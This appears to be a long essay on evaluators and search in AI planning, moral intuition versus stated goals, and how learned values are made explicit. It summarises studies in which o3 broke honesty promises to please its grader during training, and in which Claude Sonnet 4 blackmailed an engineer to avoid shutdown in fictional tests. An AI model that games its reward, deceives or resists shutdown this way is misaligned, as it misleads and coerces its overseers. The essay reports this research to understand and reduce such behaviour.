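Turner describes a boy who cares about work arriving at school, where his friends are talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays, he'll daydream about the game in mathematics, so he makes an excuse and walks away. His concern for work shapes what he thinks about next, but he never looks for the plan that would feel most like hard work, and a plan that merely looked like work would be no use to him. A boy like this would also avoid thoughts that he expects to mislead him, for the same reason that he avoids his friends. His values can therefore be imprecise and incomplete, as long as they keep him out of situations where the gaps matter.

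Turner also sketched a planning loop for an agent that wants to produce diamonds:

1. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing and predicts the result.
2. It thinks of five possible changes to the plan.
3. It predicts the result of a change and adopts the change if the new plan leads to more diamonds.
4. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement, and then it acts.

The third step compares scores. An agent that switches plans only when the new score is higher always holds the highest-scoring plan it has considered so far. If it considers ten equally good plans with independent errors, the winning score will be 1.54 standard deviations too high on average, the same as if it had ranked all ten at once. Successive versions of one plan share most of their parts and therefore most of their errors, so the real figure would be lower. Turner accepts that such an agent suffers from the optimizer's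 curse to some degree. He claims that it will make occasional moderate mistakes, whereas an agent that wants high ratings for their own sake will search for the largest mistake available.

Paul Christiano, who led the backflip experiment, was unpersuaded. He argued that generating several plans and picking the one that scores best is useful, so people will build this method into powerful AI systems, and some systems may learn it on their own. Nobody has a safe method that can replace it. The closest thing he saw to a solution was to keep the search but improve the evaluation so that it doesn't reward plans that take power away from people. Christiano also thought that Turner had not clearly distinguished two kinds of evaluator. An agent's actions can deceive or influence an evaluator out in the world, such as a mother. An evaluator that only scores plans inside the agent can make mistakes,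 but those mistakes have no special connection with dangerous actions.

Turner replied that his argument was about evaluators inside the agent, and that these become less reliable in open-ended settings because there are many more plans to misjudge. He agreed that planning is necessary and said he had no way to get the benefits of search without the risks. An agent with bad values would still be dangerous. He rejected a design that makes a high rating the agent's aim, since its designers must then build an evaluator that nothing can fool.

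The two positions are closer than they look. Turner is right that a planner can use scores without making high scores its goal, and his example shows why the difference matters. But his diamond agent still needs an evaluation that stays accurate on the plans it considers, and it will consider stranger plans as it gets better at generating them. He expects the agent to notice this and be careful. That is plausible for an agent that understands its own weaknesses well, but KataGo's defenders kept losing to new versions of an attack they had already studied, and the sketch of the loop doesn't explain how the agent would gain that understanding.

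### Models that came to side with their grader

The two boys behave alike as long as the mother's ratings are accurate, so an engineer who trains an AI system on ratings can't easily tell which kind of agent the training has produced. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers trained two copies of the same language model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what its grader, the automatic process that scores its work, rewards. If the copies then behave differently, their behavior must depend on what they learned about the grader. The researchers put the claims in training documents because a model that reads them in its instructions may infer that it is being tested.

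They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest with a supervisor but could finish the task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set swapped what the grader and the leaders favored. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

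| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The later versions also sided more with the grader on style across 14 coding tests, though the trend was stronger in some than in others. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, with no grader involved, the model's behaviour changed much less during training.

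The late version broke the promise at nearly the same high rate before it saw any documents. So the documents about finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour, and most of the gap comes from the model becoming more honest once it believed honesty would be rewarded. That still fits the boy who cares about ratings. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and it doesn't test whether the model searches through many plans.

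Turner argued that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward, which needn't make an agent want reward. Højmark and colleagues agree that a model can earn high reward without ever thinking about it. But their results show that this can't be taken for granted, because further ordinary training made o3 think about reward more.

### Limiting the damage

The simplest remedy is to compare fewer plans. Considering three plans instead of 30 cuts the exaggeration from about 2 standard deviations to 0.85, but it also gives up real improvements. Suppose the plans' true worth and the evaluator's errors each have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-scoring of three plans is then truly 0.6 better than a typical plan, and the best-scoring of 30 is 1.4 better. When errors are this harmless, a planner should search as widely as it can, even though the chosen plan will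 tend to be worse than its score. Comparing fewer plans makes sense when a wider search would bring in plans that the evaluator was never trained to judge.

A more direct remedy is to keep the planner near familiar plans, often by subtracting a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from familiar behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping the training early. It kept the planner from going too far but didn't help it find better text at a given distance. Distance is also a crude measure of danger, because a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. The penalty also rules out good new plans along with bad ones. It wouldn't have protected KataGo, because the opponent could steer the game into unfamiliar positions.

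A penalty for uncertainty is more selective, since it lets the planner choose an unfamiliar plan if there is good reason to trust the score. The version that Smith and Winkler recommend combines each score with what the planner knew beforehand:

corrected score = usual worth + (score − usual worth) × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the plans' true worth and E is the variance of the evaluator's errors. In the example with the boxes, suppose that people know from experience that such boxes hold 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5. V is then 25, and E is about 70 for the unreliable labels. The label of 60 shrinks to about 49, and the box with the exact label of 50 becomes the better choice.

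Ben-Haim points out that these probabilities are hard to get. They depend on how wrong the evaluator tends to be, which nobody knows for a farm track. If the uncertainty estimate is wrong for some plans, a wide search may find those plans too. Engineers can get a rough estimate by training several reward models and distrusting any plan that the models score differently. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such ensembles, or deliberately pessimistic scores, reduced overoptimization. But models trained on the same comparisons can share the same errors, and then they will all give the farm track a similar wrong score.

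Engineers can also ask people to judge the plans the search has found. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a search into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should raise the final true score by βd ln k if the constants stay the same from round to round. With the invented β of 0.25 and a d of 3, four rounds would add about 1 point. The calculation assumes that each round of judgements corrects the evaluator in the places where the next round will search, which was still not true in Go after nine rounds.

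## Moral intuition and explicit goals in unfamiliar situations

The ratings network overrated the farm track because the driver had never rated anything like it. Moral feelings may have the same weakness, since they also come largely from experience and people sometimes have to judge unfamiliar situations. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how far to trust such a feeling when nobody can justify it, and whether a stated goal would be a better guide.

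### A lawyer who changes her approach

Many psychologists have described moral intuitions as fast, automatic reactions. Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, defends a more favorable view. He points to neuroscience research suggesting that feelings come from a flexible learning system, which keeps revising its estimates of how good or bad situations and actions are.

Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, retells Railton's invented story of a defence lawyer in a murder trial. Her evidence is overwhelming, but she senses that she is losing the jury. As the feeling grows, she drops the detached, meticulous manner she is known for, which the jurors find cold and condescending. She looks each of them in the eye, speaks from the heart and wins the case.

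The lawyer's explicit goal is an acquittal, but at first she can't say why her present course won't achieve it. Her feeling scores an unfinished plan, much as AlphaZero's network scores an unfinished game. The feeling also goes against her usual style, so it isn't mere habit. Greene attributes her success to a long exchange between conscious reasoning and gut feeling.

Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, explains how feelings could guide people in unfamiliar situations. He thinks people build models of their surroundings that combine predictions with evaluations, and that they can inspect only a small part of these models. In his view, an intuition sums up what the model implies, like a native speaker's sense that a sentence sounds odd. Part of his evidence comes from rats in mazes. As a rat nears a fork, activity in its mental map runs ahead along each path. While the rat rests, this activity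 sometimes traces short cuts it has never taken. An animal that can try out new routes in its head is doing more than repeating what worked before. The maze studies can't settle whether moral feelings work like this, which is harder to establish.

### The siblings and the revolver

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2012; first published in 2001) describes a story that seems to show moral intuition at its worst. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister, decide to have sex once while travelling together. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. Most people who heard the story said this was wrong. They mentioned birth defects or psychological harm, which the story seems to rule out. When pressed, some admitted they had no convincing reason but kept to their verdict. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. He thinks an evolved flash of disgust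 produces the verdict and people make up most of their reasons afterwards.

Railton replies with a story about another brother and sister, Janet and Matt, who play Russian roulette to liven up their evening. Neither is shot. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and feel closer afterwards. The plan was obviously bad even though it ended well, because a plan's expected utility depends on everything that might have happened. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin for each turn, the chance that somebody dies is 1 − (5/6)², or about 31 percent.

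In Railton's view, Julie and Mark risked damaging their own relationship and those within their family. People who condemn them may be responding to that risk, even if they can't defend their verdict when an interviewer keeps challenging it. Psychological harm was a real possibility when the two made their decision, so the people who mentioned it may have been giving their actual reason.

The comparison shows that the verdict could be reasonable, but not that Haidt's subjects reached it by responding to the risk. Researchers could test this by changing the story so that the siblings grew up apart, have no family left and will never meet again. If people condemn them just as firmly, the feeling probably isn't a response to damage to the relationship.

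### Huckleberry Finn's bad principles

Sometimes a person's stated principles are worse than the feelings that oppose them. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up among slave owners and believes that helping Jim is stealing. He sets out to turn Jim in, but when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he can't go through with it. He leads them to think that the man on his raft is his father and has smallpox, so they keep their distance, and Huck concludes that he has done wrong.

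The philosopher Jonathan Bennett read this as a conflict between Huck's morality and his sympathy, in which his sympathy wins. Nomy Arpaly argues instead that Huck's time with Jim has led him to see Jim as a person like himself, though he has never put this into words, and that he therefore acts for a good moral reason without knowing it. If she is right, the guidance condition discussed earlier is false, because Huck is guided by a consideration he doesn't recognize as a reason.

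Huck also plans quickly. He predicts the men will fear infection, and he uses that fear to keep them away from Jim. He chooses this plan even though telling the truth would be better by his stated principle.

Twain wrote the story so that readers would know which side of Huck to trust. The opposite case could also occur, where a juror sincerely believes in racial equality but feels that a black defendant looks guilty. The juror should go by the principle and ignore the feeling. So Huck's example shows that an unstated evaluation can be better than a stated one, but it doesn't help anyone tell when it is.

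### What a good intuition needs

Greene agrees with Railton that intuitions can be intelligent, and sees their disagreement as one of emphasis. But he argues that a learned intuition is reliable only if the learner had good data, meaning cases like the ones they will have to judge, and a good trainer, meaning a source of feedback that matches the values in question.

In his example, someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but is poorly prepared for ice fishing in Manitoba. Even in familiar waters, the learner needs an instructor who knows which fish are worth catching, which depends on whether the goal is to sell them or to enjoy the struggle of catching them. The trainer can also be something other than a person, as when a rat's own sense of taste trains it to eat a delicious food that contains a slow, undetectable poison. The need for a good trainer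 goes beyond Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert, since quick and clear feedback can reward the wrong thing.

Railton's lawyer met both requirements because she had spent years in courtrooms and a lifetime dealing with people. But Greene points out that the lawyer learned how to win people over, a skill that can serve either side. In Railton's story, her client belongs to a disadvantaged minority and she persuades the jurors to set prejudice aside. Greene imagines a prosecutor with even better instincts, who uses equally accurate feelings about the jurors to quietly stir up their fears until they convict an innocent man.

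Greene expects moral intuitions to work fairly well within a group, where people have long experience of what happens when somebody lies or steals. Intuitions are less reliable in disputes between groups, because each group rewards its members for agreeing with it. A good learner will therefore pick up the local view of abortion or capital punishment whether or not it is right. When two groups have opposite intuitions about the same act, at least one is wrong, though both may feel equally sure.

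Railton accepts that biased experience produces biased feelings, but he is more hopeful that new experience can correct them. He cites the rapid change in attitudes to gay people after many began to live openly and others realized they already had gay friends and colleagues. He also cites children who give up meat from about the age of six to reduce animals' suffering, as they explain it, although their families eat meat. These children have learned something their families weren't rewarding. Greene agrees that attitudes to gay people changed but thinks the case may be unusual, because gay people are often born into families that are hostile to them, whereas a racist white couple won't unexpectedly have a black child. Family life therefore does less to correct many other prejudices.

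### The first-time sport fisher

A person may have to act before they can gain new experience. Greene distinguishes the process that forms an intuition, which can be very flexible and draw on years of varied experience, from the intuition itself, which can still be rigid when used. A person can override a feeling of horror but can't make it go away by deciding that it doesn't apply.

Greene thinks this is true even if an intuition comes from an unconscious predictive model. If the rules of English grammar changed overnight, the newly correct sentences would still sound wrong for a long time. But a guest who heard that a party had moved to a different address could simply drive there.

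Someone without the right training can therefore work from an explicit goal and an understanding of causes. Greene's example is a keen fisher who goes sport fishing for the first time. Suppose she has always fished for food and feels pleased when she catches a lot quickly, but now she wants one fish that is hard to land. Her feelings about good spots and good tackle suit the old aim, but she can ask which fish fight hardest, where they live and what line would hold them. Her plan may be unlike anything she has done before, though she'll keep some of her old habits, such as how she ties a knot, and suppress others.

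This is an advantage of stating a goal, and people also use it when they play an unfamiliar board game. But it only works if the fisher's beliefs about fish are true. She still needs feelings to fill in the goal, since "hard to land" doesn't specify how many hours of struggle she would enjoy.

### Stored values and predicted outcomes

In 2013 the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett independently traced this difference between feeling and reasoning to two methods in reinforcement learning. In model-free learning, an agent stores a value for each action in each situation, based on how well that action has turned out before. A model-based agent instead uses a model of its surroundings to predict where each action would lead now, and then evaluates the result. This second method is planning in the sense used here.

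A well-known experiment separates the two. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for food, let it eat until it wants no more, and put it back by the lever. Under some conditions, especially after long training, the rat starts pressing again and leaves the food uneaten.

A stored value would explain this. Suppose training has given pressing a value of 1, resting has a value of 0.2, and after each press the rat updates the value of pressing by a simple rule:

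new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

Food is now worth 0 to the rat, so the value of pressing drops to 0.9 after one press, 0.81 after two and about 0.35 after ten. The rat will press 16 times before resting looks better. A rat that predicts outcomes wouldn't press at all, because it would see that pressing leads to food it doesn't want.

People do something similar. Railton describes going down to the cellar to replace a dead light bulb and flipping the switch on the way, as he always does. He has a good plan for replacing the bulb, but the old stored value still triggers the useless action.

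Storing values takes little memory or computation, and Greene notes that a long chain of predictions offers more chances to make a mistake. In a stable world with good feedback, an agent that relies on stored values may do better than one that works everything out. Predicting outcomes also won't save the rat with the poisoned food if its model leaves out the poison. But Greene observes that a rat that predicts outcomes could at least use the information if somebody were able to explain to it that the food is deadly. A rat with only stored values couldn't use that explanation and would have to learn by getting ill.

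Greene's contrast is not quite the same as the contrast between stated and unstated evaluations. The rat that stops pressing predicts the food and doesn't want it, without stating anything. A person can state a rule about actions, such as "never push anyone", and follow it without predicting what will happen. Greene's objection to stored values is therefore a reason to predict outcomes. It is a reason to state goals only if unstated predictive models are hard to correct, as he thinks they are.

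### The footbridge and the switch

Philosophers have argued for decades about two imaginary cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In Switch, a bystander can pull a lever to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. In Footbridge, the bystander is on a bridge beside a very large man, and can save the five only by pushing him into the trolley's path, which will kill him. Most people would pull the lever, but most would not push the man. Few can satisfactorily explain the difference.

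According to Cushman, people have stored a strongly negative value for violent shoving because they have seen it hurt people and seen others punish it. They have no such history with railway levers, so in Switch no stored value counteracts the prediction that fewer people will die. Railton describes a supporting experiment in which people disliked carrying out acts that only looked harmful, such as firing a heavy fake gun in an experimenter's face or hammering a trouser leg that contained a plastic pipe.

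Greene therefore thinks the feeling about Footbridge is generally a good guide but misleads people in this case. Violence nearly always makes things worse, but in Footbridge it is stipulated to have the best result. He compares people who trust the feeling to a rat that keeps pressing the lever and explains that it has a duty to press. He thinks this account of the feeling weakens a common objection to consequentialism, the view that whether an action is right ultimately depends on its consequences. Philosophers often reject consequentialism because it implies that horrible acts are right in some imaginary cases, but people's feelings about those acts come from a world in which the acts have horrible results.

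The stipulation that the man's body would stop the trolley matters a great deal. If the bystander isn't sure of this and puts the chance at p, pushing kills one person for certain and saves five with probability p. It therefore reduces the expected number of deaths only if 5p is more than 1, so p must be above 20 percent. On a real bridge, a person might well doubt that the chance was that high. If it was lower, the horror of pushing would protect people from a bad plan that looks good in a simple sum. An explicit goal of saving the most lives gives the right answer only if the planner's predictions are right too.

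Relying on a goal still involves some intuition. Someone who calculates that pushing saves four lives still has to feel or assume that more survivors is better. Greene accepts this, but he thinks this judgement differs from an intuition about the action itself because it concerns results, so it can still apply when familiar actions start to have unfamiliar effects.

### Railton's classroom cases

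Railton finds Cushman's explanation promising but doubts it is complete. Stored values change with experience, so if the cellar light stayed broken for weeks, he would eventually stop flipping the switch. Yet people who have studied trolley cases for years still feel that pushing the man is much worse than pulling the lever. A predictive model that picks up some real difference between the cases would explain why the feeling lasts.

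Railton gave his ethics students further cases and had them vote anonymously. In Beckon, the bystander lures a large man onto the track with a friendly gesture, so that the man's body stops the trolley. In Wave, the bystander waves five workers off the track, but another worker sees the gesture and steps into danger. In Bus, the bystander pushes a large man onto a suicide bomber, which kills both men but saves five passengers. He also asked the students how their trust in a friend would change if they learned that the friend had done each of these things.

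| Case | Approve of the act | Would trust the friend more | Would trust the friend less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 85% | 26% | 18% |
| Footbridge | 41% | 0% | 78% |
| Beckon | 42% | 0% | 79% |
| Wave | 87% | 20% | 13% |
| Bus | 70% | 41% | 20% |

A stored dislike of shoving can't explain these answers by itself. Most students approved of a violent push in Bus and disapproved of a harmless-looking gesture in Beckon, though they approved of almost the same gesture in Wave. Railton suggests that the students were imagining what sort of person could do each thing. Someone who can calmly lure a man to his death seems callous, while someone who tackles a bomber seems brave. He adds that several studies have linked willingness to push in Footbridge to psychopathic traits or low empathy.

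These were informal polls of between 33 and 45 students, who saw the results of earlier votes. Railton says they are no substitute for experiments. The cases also differ in many ways at once. Greene suspects that Bus triggers some horror at the push, which people easily override because of the threat. Still, the polls make it hard to believe that the feeling responds only to muscular force.

If Railton is right, the feeling about Footbridge contains good information, but much of it concerns the character of someone who would push, while the bystander has to decide whether to push now. Railton himself doesn't think the worry about character is a decisive reason to let five people die, and by the end of one term 56 percent of his students said they should push. Because a feeling doesn't come with an explanation of what it is about, a person can easily mistake an accurate judgement of one thing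 for a judgement of another. Putting the question into words is one way to catch the mistake.

Some intuitions shift much faster. Railton asked students whether engineers should program self-driving cars to swerve to save five pedestrians if this would kill the passenger, and only 38 percent said yes. He then asked whose position they had imagined themselves in, and about two thirds had pictured themselves inside the car. After they saw that result, 57 percent said yes, and a week later 63 percent did. Their evaluations changed because they noticed they had been looking at the case from one side and then looked from the other, not because they had adopted a new principle.

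### Does clever learning earn trust?

A feeling can come from an impressive learning system and still be wrong. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* makes this point against Railton and others who stress how sophisticated moral learning is. It argues that philosophers who rest an argument on a moral intuition still need to give a reason to trust that particular intuition. This seems correct, since the Go program KataGo also learned by a sophisticated method and still loses to a strategy simple enough for people to copy.

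The demand is hard to meet because people seldom know what shaped their feelings. Setman (2022), in *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks*, notes that they may not be responsible for those influences either, since nobody chooses the society that supplies their early data and training. He argues that praise and blame help by making people more sensitive to reasons they had been missing. For example, a colleague's anger may be the first sign that a joke was cruel. But blame is also feedback from a trainer, so it improves people's judgement only if those doing the blaming have reasonable values, unlike Huck's neighbours, who would have blamed him for helping Jim.

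### Training a language model on reasons

Greene and Railton mostly discuss feelings that people acquire from examples and rewards. A learner can also study explanations of why one action is better than another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Teaching Claude Why*, using Anthropic's language model Claude.

Their tests put the model in fictional situations where it had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. One version, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests. The researchers then trained it further on various sets of examples.

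| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more discussion of ethics and values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right behaviour in situations very similar to the tests made surprisingly little difference. Examples that also explained the behaviour worked much better. Examples of the model giving advice were the least like the tests, because a person faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it, but they matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader audit of bad behaviour, while training on dilemmas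 similar to the tests hadn't improved results on audits outside them.

The quality of the explanations seems to have been crucial. Before training, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document about how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped this step, misbehaviour rose to 19 percent. But the rewriting may have changed more than the reasons, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work. They also ran most of these experiments on smaller and older Claude models.

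These results complicate Greene's choice between trained intuition and an explicit goal, because training can include stated reasons, and the resulting evaluation may then work better in unfamiliar cases. But learning from a stated reason is different from consulting it while planning. An apprentice electrician learns to switch off the power at the main panel because a live wire could kill her. Years later, she does it without thinking. The reason shaped this habit, but she no longer needs to recall it in an ordinary house. In a building with a second power supply, the habit isn't enough. She has to remember that the point was to make the wires safe and work out that one of them may still be live.

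It isn't clear whether the Claude experiments changed the model's evaluation of actions directly or made its good behaviour depend on stating reasons. In one published test, the model trained on advice listed five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative and accepted the shutdown. It wrote out its reasons before it acted, but it might have behaved as well without them. Researchers could check by making the same model choose an action immediately, without writing anything first. If it still refused to blackmail anyone, the training would have changed its evaluation of blackmail directly. If it went back to blackmail, its good behaviour would depend on stating the reasons each time.

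## Putting a learned evaluation into words

The electrician can recall the reason for her habit because somebody once explained it to her. Most preferences come without an explanation, so a person who wants to state them has to work out what they are, and can get it wrong. Engineers who want to know what a trained network favours have the same problem, though they can at least look inside the network.

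### A signal that keeps or discards thoughts

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed an account of how likings guide thought and lead people to talk about values. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023), he suggests that the brain attaches a number, which he calls valence, to whatever a person is thinking. If the thought "I could open the window" has positive valence, it stays, and the person will probably open the window. If its valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and comes up with another, partly at random. Innate reactions to things like pain and food sometimes set valence directly, as a reward would. Otherwise, the brain guesses a thought's valence from past experience, much as a critic does.

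Valence can rank plans because a thought can include a plan's result. Walking upstairs is dull, but the thought "I'm going to get a sweater" includes being warm. A plan's valence can also depend on how the person thinks of it. Going to the gym may be appealing as a way to keep a New Year's resolution and unappealing as an hour in a loud, cold room.

In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* (2023), Byrnes uses this to explain why people sincerely profess values they don't act on. He treats the valence of a thought as roughly a weighted average over its parts, with more weight on whatever the person is attending to. For example, when a smoker who wants to quit thinks of lighting a cigarette, 80 percent of her attention might be on the taste, worth +5, and 20 percent on being a smoker, worth −6 (the numbers are invented). The average is 4 − 1.2 = 2.8, so she lights it. When she thinks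 of telling a friend that she's going to quit, 80 percent of her attention might be on being someone who quits, worth +6, and 20 percent on missing cigarettes, worth −5. The average is 4.8 − 1 = 3.8, so she says it. She isn't lying, but speaking is an action with its own valence, which depends heavily on how the words make her look to herself and others.

Statements about broad concepts can be even less informative. Byrnes likes "capitalism" and a friend of his dislikes it, but they usually agree about particular economic policies. They also disagree about what counts as capitalism, and the two disagreements mostly cancel out. Someone who knew only their statements about capitalism would expect them to disagree about policy more than they do.

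Byrnes supports his account mainly with everyday examples and his reading of neuroscience. He also defines valence so that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them is positive, which means no example of someone acting against their valence could refute him. He could still be wrong that the brain has one signal with all these effects.

### Can people be wrong about their own values?

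People sometimes get what they thought they wanted and find that they don't much care for it. John Wentworth and David Lorell start from this common experience in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024). They conclude that people have beliefs about their own values and revise those beliefs in response to evidence. The evidence is reward, meaning the brain's own signals, such as pleasure and disgust.

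Their example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. A diner enjoys it and concludes that it is good. Then he learns that he's eating ant larvae, and he feels disgusted. Suppose he was 80 percent sure that he valued the dish before he found out. If he thinks he would feel such disgust 10 percent of the time at food he values and 90 percent of the time at food he doesn't, his confidence should fall to 31 percent. But if he knows that he recoils from any insect, he would expect disgust either way, perhaps 90 percent of the time at food he values and 95 percent at food he doesn't. The same disgust should then lower his confidence only to 79 percent.

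It's less obvious what these beliefs are about. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), also by Wentworth and Lorell, compares a person's values to a fictional character. Harry Potter doesn't exist, but readers can still learn about him and be wrong about him, because the books describe him fairly consistently. Likewise, a person has values to the extent that a consistent set of them would neatly summarize their rewards. Someone who thinks he values power might find that he hates stepping on people to get it. If he would always have hated it, he has learned something about his values. But if the birth of a child changes what he finds rewarding, his values have changed. Wentworth and Lorell accept that people's rewards might not fit any neat summary, in which case there would be no values to be right or wrong about.

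De Font Reaulx defends the similar view that reward is evidence about a basic value that the mind represents and pursues. He argues that people seem to learn new ultimate goals, and that this learning must aim at something other than the goals they haven't learned yet.

Byrnes and Wentworth argued about this in the comments on Wentworth's *What Is the Alignment Problem?* (2025). Byrnes holds that the brain's value function is separate from its model of the world, as AlphaZero's value network is separate from the rules that predict the next position. A fish probably has a value function without any model of it. An adult human's model of the world may include a model of their own value function, just as it includes a model of their own arm, but that model is distinct from the value function and doesn't make the decisions.

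Wentworth had thought that people's estimates of their values directly drive their decisions. Byrnes asked what would connect those estimates, rather than some other part of the person's model of the world, to action. Wentworth then accepted that neither people's values nor their estimates of them can directly control what they do, because people sometimes knowingly act against their values. He still thinks that the mind estimates values, but says he has many open questions about how it does so.

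They also disagreed about the word "values". Byrnes thinks Wentworth's account describes what most people call desires. He imagines someone who stays in bed after the alarm, although this means missing a train and walking to work in the rain. That person would say that staying in bed doesn't accord with their values, but they obviously want to do it. Byrnes would also be happy for someone to stop his nose from itching, but if he really wanted children, he wouldn't want someone to remove that wish. Wentworth replied that scratching an itch is a value too, just not a very important one.

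In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), Wentworth suggests that people can find their values by imagining things and noticing which ones they yearn for. One reader objected that he values helping sick friends but finds the thought of driving over with their groceries mostly annoying. Wentworth's test would miss this value, though asking the reader would reveal it.

Byrnes has the better argument about what drives decisions, since animals choose between actions without describing themselves. Wentworth and Lorell are right that a claim about one's own values can be mistaken and that experience can correct it. If both points are correct, putting a value into words doesn't make a person act on it. For example, a smoker can accurately describe her wish to quit and still light a cigarette.

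### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

Nobody can yet read a person's value function directly and compare it with what they say. Researchers can do something like this with AlphaZero. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in its network. Their method works like this:

1. Choose a concept that a formula can score, such as Stockfish's measure of king safety, and score about 100,000 positions from human games.
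2. Run AlphaZero's network on the same positions and record the activity in one of its layers.
3. Find the weighted sum of this activity that best predicts the scores.
4. Test the prediction on 30,000 new positions.

If the prediction is good, that layer contains information about king safety in a simple form. Repeating the test on an untrained network shows whether the information comes from training.

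For many concepts it had. McGrath and colleagues could predict them with high though imperfect accuracy, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. They also tried to predict the network's value v from nothing but the difference in the number of pieces:

v ≈ tanh(w₁ × pawns + w₂ × knights + w₃ × bishops + w₄ × rooks + w₅ × queens + b)

Here "pawns" means the player's pawns minus the opponent's, and the other pieces are counted the same way. b is a constant, and tanh maps the total to between −1 and 1. Early in training, the weights meant little. After 128,000 training steps, they were close to the values taught in chess books, where a queen is worth about nine pawns.

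This is a readable statement of something AlphaZero learned, but the number nine is part of the researchers' summary, not part of the program. The summary also omits a great deal. Most of the patterns that McGrath and colleagues found in the network's later layers remain unexplained. Their method finds correlations, so detecting a concept in the network doesn't show that AlphaZero uses it.

Two evaluations can match closely without meaning quite the same thing. McGrath and colleagues could predict Stockfish's overall score from AlphaZero's network quite well, but a few predictions were badly wrong. In all 12 of the extreme errors that favoured White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such captures because its search plays them out. AlphaZero's network seems to account for them, because its search may stop halfway through an exchange.

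### Teaching grandmasters by example

Looking for human concepts can't reveal anything that people don't already have a name for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that were new to people. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse line from the same position. Write z⁺ for the network's activity at some step of the better line and z⁻ for its activity at the same step of the worse one. They searched for a simple list of weights c such that

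c · z⁺ ≥ c · z⁻

at every step. Such a list picks out something that the better line has more of. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)

To filter out useless concepts, Schut and colleagues kept only those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and then do better on new positions. This eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 percent of the rest as already familiar, because they weren't distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with human games.

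Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
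| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four players went from 25 percent correct to 47 percent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. With so few players and no comparison group, this is weak evidence that they learned the particular concepts. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge.

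In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could profitably sacrifice the queen a few moves later, which would have lost without the pawn move.

That explains one move, but nobody has a good name for what it shares with the other puzzles in its group. Schut and colleagues found it hard to label the concepts without oversimplifying them, and they never showed the players any labels. If the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts, they learned them as a student learns from a master's games. One planner can therefore learn an evaluation from another without anyone stating it, but they can't debate it while it remains unstated.

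### Principles extracted from people's choices

Engineers have also tried to derive written principles from recorded choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) starts with pairs of answers and a record of which one somebody preferred, the same kind of data that trains a reward model. A language model suggests principles that might explain the choices, such as "prefer the answer that gets to the point". The program tests these principles and keeps a short list, called a constitution. Another language model then tries to reproduce the original choices using the list, as a check on it.

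In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on three collections of preferences, with six language model set-ups. They applied each list of principles either by having a language model read the whole list and pick an answer, or by counting each principle as one vote and taking the majority. They also tried a refined method that discards weak principles early and rewrites doubtful ones using cases where those principles failed.

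| | Original method | Refined method |
|---|---|---|
| Choices reproduced by a language model | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Choices reproduced by majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Agreement between the two | 73.4% | 78.4% |

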